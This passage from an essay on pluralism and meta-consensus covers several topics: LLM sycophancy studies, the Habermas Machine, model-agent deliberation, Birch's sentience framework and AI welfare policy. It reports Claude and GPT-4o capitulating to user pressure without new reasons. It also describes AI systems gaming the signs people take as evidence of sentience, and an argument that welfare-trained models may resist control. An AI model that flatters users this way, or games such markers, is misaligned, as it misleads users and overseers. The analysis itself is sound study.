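Whose views go into the window also matters. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a pluralistic aim and a real human population to measure it against. Only four of the 29 concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those examined countries or social groups separately. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers must show that the views a model presents belong in the window, not just count how many it covers.

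### When a model agrees with whoever is speaking

In PluralEval, models also covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own belief. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) explains why this is a problem for pluralism. Suppose a model tells one user that the Bloomfield Track should close and another that it should stay open, each time because the user said so first. Its answers cover both sides when researchers pool them, but each user has seen only their own opinion.

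They propose three behaviours for a conversation about contested values:

- **Scoping:** the model makes clear that the view it expresses is partial and one of several.
- **Signalling:** the model names the conflict between the user's view and other reasonable views or the evidence.
- **Repair:** the model changes its position because of new evidence, a new argument or a neglected value, and not because the user insists.

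In their worked example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user replies that the model is too cautious, and the model says that the plan makes sense. This counts as capitulation because the user has offered no new reason.

To test real models, they wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contested claim and then insists on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them and GPT-4o answered 100. Three outside annotators coded the replies.

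| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Revisions that were capitulation | 49.1% | 62.3% |

Both models held firm most often on factual claims and gave way most often on interpersonal and professional questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative because it tested two models with prompts they had written themselves. The user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, so moving towards it was not always a fault.

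Their summary score is less reliable than these percentages. It multiplies the marks for scoping, signalling and repair, so an answer without scoping scores zero. Only 11.6 per cent of Claude's replies to pressure included scoping, so their average cannot exceed 0.116, yet the reported average is 0.21. Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe their capitulation rates as lower bounds, although the annotators coded ambiguous cases as capitulation, which would raise the rates.

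Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a boundary of its own, because someone has to decide which reasons justify a change of mind. A strict annotator might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while another might also accept lived experience, so the same conversation would get different scores. Epidemiologists and residents near a polluted site have the same dispute. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting the range of scores from different judges, stating the standard used, or choosing judges who reflect the people who will use the system.

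Developers can reasonably use a model to remind someone of opposing views, but neither kind of test justifies treating the model's list as complete or expecting it to stay the same when someone argues against it. Newer models may do better, since the ones in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a system from Google DeepMind that drafts statements for people with different opinions to endorse. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. Its developers published their main experiments in 2024, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

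1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions and selects the statements that the group will see.
5. The members rank these statements and criticize the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the criticisms, and the members rank those too.

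The experiments used groups of up to five people and took about 15 minutes per question. The developers trained the system on data from 2,110 people in the UK. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and were less divided afterwards. The system gave minority opinions roughly proportionate weight in the first statements and too much weight in the statements revised after criticism. The developers obtained similar results with a representative UK sample.

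Flechtner objects that participants may like a statement without understanding one another's reasons. They may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the model may have found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner says only that the result fits both explanations, and suggests using the DRI to tell them apart.

Flechtner's objection is sound, but the DRI is a poor way to settle it, because a compromise between people with opposed reasons can lower the score, as it probably would have in Colorado. It would be better to ask participants directly, before and after, whether they consider the opinions they reject legitimate.

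Flechtner also argues that the Habermas Machine depends on predicting rankings, and that language models struggle to produce coherent ones. This argument is less convincing because the developers trained the prediction model on people's actual rankings, found that it beat a much larger general-purpose model, and had real participants judge the results.

Tessler and colleagues defend AI mediation mainly on grounds of scale. Their example is the US system for allocating donated kidneys, which improved after 20 years of public consultation. A human mediator could not combine a thousand written opinions, but the Habermas Machine might find common ground within 100 tables of ten people, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and Tessler and colleagues admit that very large groups might end up with short, bland statements.

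They also point out that the system could state what a group agrees on and what it still disputes, instead of aiming for consensus. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. These reports are the best evidence that the process might support a meta-consensus, though people can learn what opponents think without accepting it as legitimate. Tessler and colleagues mention "meta-consensus", but they mean accepting an outcome because the process was fair, which a losing voter can do while despising the winners' values.

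Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to each other. Tessler and colleagues say this may help people speak more honestly, but accept that it can reduce trust and empathy. In Dryzek and Niemeyer's account of Colorado, progress came from a long confrontation with the other side's values, which this procedure removes. The experiments therefore support using the machine to draft acceptable statements, but do not show that it produces meta-consensus.

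### Models in place of people

Flechtner's own study tests whether groups of models can themselves deliberate. Groups of five model agents discussed one of twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies for two rounds, and filled in the DRI survey before and after. Some groups received only a basic instruction to deliberate, others received detailed advice on how to do it well, and control groups skipped the discussion. With eleven model configurations and five repetitions of each combination of configuration, topic and condition, there were 1,980 runs.

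| Measure | Model groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI score | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The model figures for DRI and diversity come from the groups with detailed advice. The human figure for discussion quality comes from a separate European deliberative poll.

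The models argued politely and gave reasons, but their reasoning hardly became more consistent. The confidence interval for their DRI gain runs from −0.004 to 0.076, so the true effect could be zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on the topic of the bridge in Fremantle, while scores fell on Swiss healthcare and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that models do worst on the most value-laden questions, though twelve topics are too few to be sure.

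The low diversity is partly due to the design, because nine of the eleven configurations used one model for all five agents. Groups that mixed model families reached about 9.5, still only half the human level. Flechtner suggests that the models "already share the meta-consensus human deliberation has to construct". This is not quite meta-consensus in Dryzek and Niemeyer's sense, because agents that barely disagree have little disagreement to recognise as legitimate. Flechtner also concedes that the DRI does not capture this recognition.

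In a smaller pilot, Flechtner tried to create more disagreement by sorting real assembly members' survey answers into five clusters per topic, having a model write a value profile for each cluster, and assigning one profile to each agent. In 60 discussions, on three topics and with two models, starting diversity rose from 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI still did not improve (−0.06, not statistically significant). The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas people came to agree more about both, especially policies.

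Flechtner takes this to mean that the models adjusted their values to fit the policies they already preferred. But that should have raised the DRI, which did not rise. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, which no assembly asks of its members. Some profiles also came from a cluster of one person, so the groups were more polarized than the assemblies they imitated.

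The main study used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since come out, so the results may not hold for current systems.

Flechtner also draws on a 2025 study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, which compared 54 models with 526 people from 24 deliberations. The models averaged a DRI score of 0.18 and the people 0.34. People did better in 19 of the 24 deliberations, but 31 of the 54 models performed about as well as people on average, and the latest reasoning models had no clear advantage. The comparison favours the people, because they had already deliberated and the models answered without seeing any of the discussion. Deliberation usually raises human scores by about 0.1, so it could account for much of the gap.

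Flechtner concludes that models can serve as tools, for example to summarize, translate or prompt reflection, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a further reason not to let models stand in for people. Shao used agents to replay 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent, a version of DeepSeek, started from one participant's original answer. Among the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the model groups in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple", 99 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed,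 and 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A logic puzzle has a correct answer, so these figures do not apply directly to disputes about values. On political topics, Flechtner's model groups diverged slightly where human groups converged, which is the opposite error. An organizer who replaced an assembly with models could therefore get too much agreement on one question and too little on another, with no simple way to correct for it.

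## Birch's meta-consensus on which beings may be sentient

Crabs cannot take part in a citizens' jury, so people must decide how to treat them while disagreeing about whether crabs feel anything. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) uses meta-consensus to reach a policy despite that disagreement. Birch defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The disputed cases include insects, human fetuses, AI systems and people who are unresponsive after a brain injury.

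The book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who spent about five months unresponsive at 26 because of inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube. She later reported that she had been frightened and in pain, and had tried to hold her breath to escape it. Birch concludes that nobody should presume a being is not sentient when its sentience is a realistic possibility, but it is difficult to say which possibilities are realistic.

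### The zone of reasonable disagreement

Birch's "zone of reasonable disagreement" contains the views that people should take seriously when they debate actions that will change lives. A position is reasonable if a reasonable person could hold it after consulting all the relevant evidence. Reasonable people respond to evidence, want to reach agreement with their opponents, and have values that are not "completely abhorrent".

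Birch describes three invented characters whose views fall outside the range of legitimate disagreement. One insists that antibacterial soap causes bacteria appalling pain unless you first anaesthetize them by soaking your hands in orange juice. Another believes, like Descartes, that the pineal gland is the seat of consciousness, and refuses to look at newer evidence. A third wants to maximize the suffering of all animals. Nobody has a complete theory of sentience that could refute the first character, but Birch objects that this person demands that others change how they live without offering any evidence.

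The zone also includes views that Birch thinks are probably false. Epiphenomenalists, for example, hold that experiences have no physical effects, so a crab's pain could never explain its behaviour. Birch includes this view only if its supporters do not insist on it dogmatically. The same view can therefore be inside or outside the zone depending on how someone holds it. Dryzek and Niemeyer's test against dogmatism has the same problem.

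### Five positions on the brain

Birch borrows the term "meta-consensus" from political theory and applies it to the science of sentience. He cites List's work on meta-agreement and Dryzek's 2010 book *Foundations and Frontiers of Deliberative Governance*, whose fifth chapter Dryzek wrote with Niemeyer. Birch proposes that researchers who disagree about which brain mechanisms sentience requires can still accept five positions as realistic possibilities.

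The positions concern three parts of the brain. The neocortex is the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and the granular prefrontal cortex is a region at its front that is much larger in primates. The midbrain lies deeper and evolved much earlier. Birch assigned the theorists to the positions, and the last column shows what each position implies for crabs.

| Position | What sentience requires | Theorists | Could a crab be sentient? |
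|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Mechanisms found only in primates, such as the granular prefrontal cortex | Rolls; LeDoux, for the most demanding kinds of consciousness | No |
| R2 | The mammalian neocortex | Beck and Eccles; Hameroff | No |
| R3 | The neocortex, or other brain mechanisms that do similar work, as in birds | Dehaene; Lau; Lamme; Damasio (between R3 and R4) | Possibly |
| R4 | Mechanisms centred on the midbrain, in vertebrates only | Merker, Panksepp and Solms (neutral between R4 and R5) | No |
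| R5 | Mechanisms centred on the midbrain, or others that do similar work, as in insects | Barron and Klein; Ginsburg and Jablonka; Feinberg and Mallatt; Tye | Possibly |

Birch says that everyone should also be able to agree on the order of the positions, from least to most inclusive. But a position later in the order can exclude animals that an earlier one allows. Under R3, an octopus could be sentient if part of its brain functions like a neocortex, while R4 rules out every animal without a backbone. Someone who moved from R3 to R4 might become more confident that frogs are sentient but would have to conclude that octopuses are not. This matters little for policy, because a single credible position is enough to start a discussion of precautions, but it weakens the claim that researchers can place their disagreement on a shared scale.

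Birch excludes theories that tie sentience to language as too strict, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe vividly what they experienced in the meantime. At the other extreme, he excludes the view that a spinal cord could support sentience by itself, and theories based on the cerebellum. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normal cognition, even though the cerebellum usually has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. Birch excludes all these views because they have too little evidence behind them to guide grave decisions, but he does not claim that they are certainly false.

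### Crabs and brain death

Birch then asks whether a system is a *sentience candidate*, which people can answer now, instead of whether it is sentient. A system is a candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policy cannot responsibly ignore, and the evidence is rich enough to help people identify welfare risks and design precautions. A system that falls short is an *investigation priority* if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

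Under R3 and R5, crabs might be sentient, so the details of their brains and behaviour matter. Crabs have brain regions that integrate information, and hermit crabs trade off the voltage of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. Birch classes crabs, lobsters and crayfish as sentience candidates, and penaeid shrimps, which belong to a different suborder, as investigation priorities.

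Three principles connect this classification to action:

1. People ought to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if the precautions are less than proportionate.
2. It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk suffering for a sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
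3. Informed, democratic and inclusive processes should decide what is proportionate, and should revisit their decisions as evidence emerges.

A cook who is sure that crabs feel nothing must therefore still think about stunning them before boiling. Birch believes a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning would be proportionate, but he presents this as a proposal for debate. He suggests a citizens' panel should decide, by asking whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent.

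Before taking part in public dialogues on genome editing, Birch worried about "expertise laundering", in which experts present their opinions to a panel and get them back as the will of the people. He came away reassured because the panel deferred to the experts on the science but disagreed with them on many questions of value.

Brain death gives the opposite result, because none of the five positions allows for sentience without a functioning brain, even if the patient's heart beats for a time and the spinal cord still works. Doctors may therefore remove organs from registered donors, and courts do not entertain the argument that all living tissue might feel something. Birch describes this as a hidden meta-consensus. It is good evidence that people can set speculation aside when much is at stake, but the shared belief that dead brains feel nothing is agreement at the simple level, since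 a doctor could hold it and still think R5 absurd.

### How Birch differs from Dryzek and Niemeyer

In 2006, Dryzek and Niemeyer applied epistemic meta-consensus to climate science, genetic modification and illness near polluted sites, although Birch writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had discussed meta-consensus in relation to scientific disagreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer were concerned with scientific claims in public disputes, while Birch is more interested in disagreement among scientists.

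Birch relies on overlapping consensus to support an ethical duty to avoid gratuitous suffering. Dryzek and Niemeyer thought overlapping consensus had little to offer people outside liberalism. Birch's list of supporters is much broader than Waldron's. Followers of Indian religions can derive the duty from *ahimsa*, or non-violence, and followers of Abrahamic religions can derive it from stewardship of creation. Kantians can regard it as part of a duty to cultivate their own good character. Utilitarians and defenders of animal rights can accept it too.

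Waldron's doubt about hard cases still applies, because a Jain and a crab fisherman can both oppose gratuitous suffering and still disagree about catching crabs. Birch accepts that the principle is thin and leaves such cases to the panels. Adenitire, in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), worries that the search for agreement will produce only minimal protection for animals, particularly since Birch includes academic positions that deny them moral status.

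The biggest difference is who decides which disagreements are legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer hold that a meta-consensus has to come from the people in the dispute, and that a theorist who settles its content in advance has overspecified it. Birch chose the five positions himself and argues that everyone "should be able to recognize" them as realistic. He calls this a "proposed" meta-consensus, which researchers are free to accept or amend, but until they do, it is one philosopher's well-informed view of what they ought to agree on.

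### Do researchers accept the range?

Surveys of researchers give only indirect evidence of meta-consensus, because they record what people believe and not which rival views they find credible. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, polled 247 attendees of two consciousness conferences in 2025. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 74 per cent of respondents chose fish, 48 per cent flies and 21 per cent plants. About a fifth therefore held a view that Birch would keep out of policy. They could still accept his range if they thought the evidence for conscious plants was too weak to act on. The survey did not cover that question, and it concerned consciousness in general, which need not involve feeling good or bad.

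The results also show that an expert's summary of a field can miss the views of people in it. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers cite a 2023 article that described answers about when consciousness begins as ranging from 24–26 weeks of gestation to around the first birthday. In the survey, 13 per cent favoured a date before 24 weeks, outside the article's range, and only 6 per cent favoured one around or after six months of age.

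In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers, and 51 per cent attributed consciousness, defined as self-awareness, to at least some insects. Respondents attributed consciousness less widely within groups of animals they were less confident about. They seem to have treated "I don't know" as "no", and Birch's framework depends on distinguishing those answers.

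The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* is the closest thing to agreement at the second level. Its signatories hold that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including crabs and insects, and that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting an animal. Forty scientists and philosophers signed it in 2024, and The Debrief reported nearly 600 signatories by May 2026.

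The signatures support taking the inclusive end of Birch's range seriously. But people who disagreed had no reason to sign, and a signatory need not think that R1 is credible. Some researchers don't accept rival theories as credible. Critics have called integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, "pseudoscience". Birch thinks it fairer to call the theory an outlier.

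### Objections

The most direct challenge to the boundary concerns biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient. Birch calls it reasonable but highly speculative and puts it in the zone of reasonable disagreement, yet it falls outside the range of R1 to R5. Lakhany argues in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026) that Birch therefore faces a dilemma. If he lets biopsychism count in practice, every plant and microbe becomes a sentience candidate and the framework offers no guidance. If he excludes it for lack of scientific evidence, he relies on a standard that biopsychists consider irrelevant, and so takes sides in the dispute he meant to stay out of.

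Birch anticipated part of this in the book. He says biopsychists can accept R1 to R5 as a guide for now if they recognize that their view is speculative and hope for better evidence later. This reply works for a cautious biopsychist but not for one who thinks Birch is asking for the wrong kind of evidence. Birch would do better to accept the second half of the dilemma. His framework is neutral between many theories of sentience but not about what counts as evidence, and a policy that was neutral about both would provide no grounds for rejecting the claim about soap.

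Birch's text also leaves the zone's boundary unclear. Birch introduces the zone for decisions that affect real lives, but then includes biopsychism in it as a hypothesis that should not guide such decisions. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, read this passage as excluding biopsychism, while Lakhany reads Birch as including it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why midbrain theories are not "speculative" too, and say that telling speculation from credible evidence takes "a sensitive nose".

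Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also object that Birch claims a meta-consensus and then discusses reputable theorists who deny its claims. This objection is less convincing if it means only that some theorists deny that particular animals are sentient. A theorist who thinks that insects feel nothing can still accept that they might be sentient, which is all a meta-consensus requires.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's criticism of precaution is stronger. Birch argues that treating sentient beings as unfeeling usually does more harm than treating unfeeling things as sentient. They reply that this depends on which mistake one most wants to avoid. Someone worried about pain in fish will restrict fishing on weak evidence, while someone worried about the freedom and livelihood of people who fish will wait for strong evidence. Zuradzki, in *The varieties of precaution* (2026), similarly asks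 for a justification that takes account of differences between domains. Birch can answer that calling an animal a sentience candidate only starts a discussion, and that the panel may decide to do nothing. For example, he says people might have no proportionate way to help dust mites even if the mites turned out to be candidates.

Birch's proposal therefore depends heavily on the panels. He suggests 150 to 450 members, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think is too many for a real discussion. Someone must also decide beforehand which policies the members will consider, and if experts do this, a crucial step is no longer democratic. *Sentience and society* raises the concern that Birch's division between experts who assess evidence and a public that weighs responses takes too little account of values within science. Birch admits that calling a possibility "irresponsible to ignore" involves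 a value judgement. Experts therefore make part of the ethical decision when they decide that crabs are sentience candidates and penaeid shrimps are not.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also expect human panels to favour humans. They imagine giving insects seats on a panel in proportion to their numbers, their probability of sentience and their degree of sentience. If there are 10<sup>19</sup> insects, with a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and a millionth of a human's degree of sentience, they would count as much as 10<sup>12</sup> people and have more than a hundred representatives for each human one. No ordinary panel would agree to raze London to save the insects that die there, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find nothing in Birch's principles that clearly explains why not.

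Birch does not seem to have answered them directly. In a reply to other critics, *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026), he argues that robust rights for individual insects are untenable. That makes the radical conclusion less likely but leaves open how much a very large number of insects should count. His principles also do not require adding up interests in this way, since they concern precautions against gratuitous suffering. The calculation is therefore a problem mainly for people who already believe that small chances of sentience should be multiplied by large populations.

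### Artificial intelligence

R1 to R5 are about brains, so they are of little use for judging whether an AI is sentient. For that, Birch turns to theories that identify consciousness with a type of computation. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many specialized systems to use it. If only this large-scale organization matters, a computer with the same organization could be sentient. Birch thinks it is reasonable to doubt this, because the fine workings of neurons may matter too, but he wants policymakers to take the possibility seriously.

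He therefore proposes looking for "deep computational markers", signs that a system contains something like a global workspace, even if it learned this in training rather than by design. What a system says is weaker evidence because of the "gaming problem": an AI system or its designer may learn which behaviours people treat as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason. For example, a chatbot can describe a burn vividly because its training text contains many human descriptions of burns. This problem doesn't arise when a hermit crab abandons its shell, because the crab hasn't learned from human descriptions of pain.

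Birch also proposes a "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should go further than current technology warrants to allow for credible future developments. Companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate would need a licence and have to sign up to a code of practice.

These proposals assume that computational theories are at least credible, and some people reject that. Lori Marino's commentary on Birch's *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) is titled *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 6 per cent of respondents thought that some current AI systems were conscious and 39 per cent thought that some future ones would be.

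In *AI Consciousness* (2025), Birch warns that millions of users may wrongly attribute human-like consciousness to AI companions that are only mimicking people. He also warns of the opposite danger, that AI might achieve alien forms of consciousness that current theories are too immature to confirm or rule out. In an interview published as *What if AI becomes conscious?* (2025), he calls AI consciousness a political question because people who form relationships with AI systems may soon demand legal protection for them.

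In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The ban applies only to extreme cases, not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) contrasted this with the view of Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. Suleyman later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026). He argued that models will become very hard to control if developers train them to believe that their welfare matters.

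Suleyman has argued that models do not suffer, which is a claim about sentience, and that protecting them is dangerous, which is a claim about whether a precaution is proportionate. The second claim could be right even if models do suffer. Someone who thinks Claude is a sentience candidate might still reject a measure that weakens human control, while someone who thinks Claude's sentience very unlikely might accept the ban because it barely affects ordinary users.

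The argument about control also applies more strongly to some precautions than to others. Suleyman is concerned about what models learn in training, but Anthropic's ban is a rule for users. A company could in principle enforce such a rule without teaching the model anything about its own welfare.

The ban has a different weakness under Birch's framework. Birch would ask the person worried about soap for evidence that antibacterial agents in particular hurt bacteria. Anthropic would likewise need evidence that cruel messages in particular feel bad to a model, and Birch would discount the model's own complaints as evidence.

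The two sides do not yet have a meta-consensus about AI sentience. Suleyman's denial, as reported, leaves little room for the possibility that he is wrong, while Anthropic is uncertain and so allows that he may be right. Under Birch's third principle, a citizens' panel could still judge whether the ban is proportionate without deciding whether Claude feels anything.
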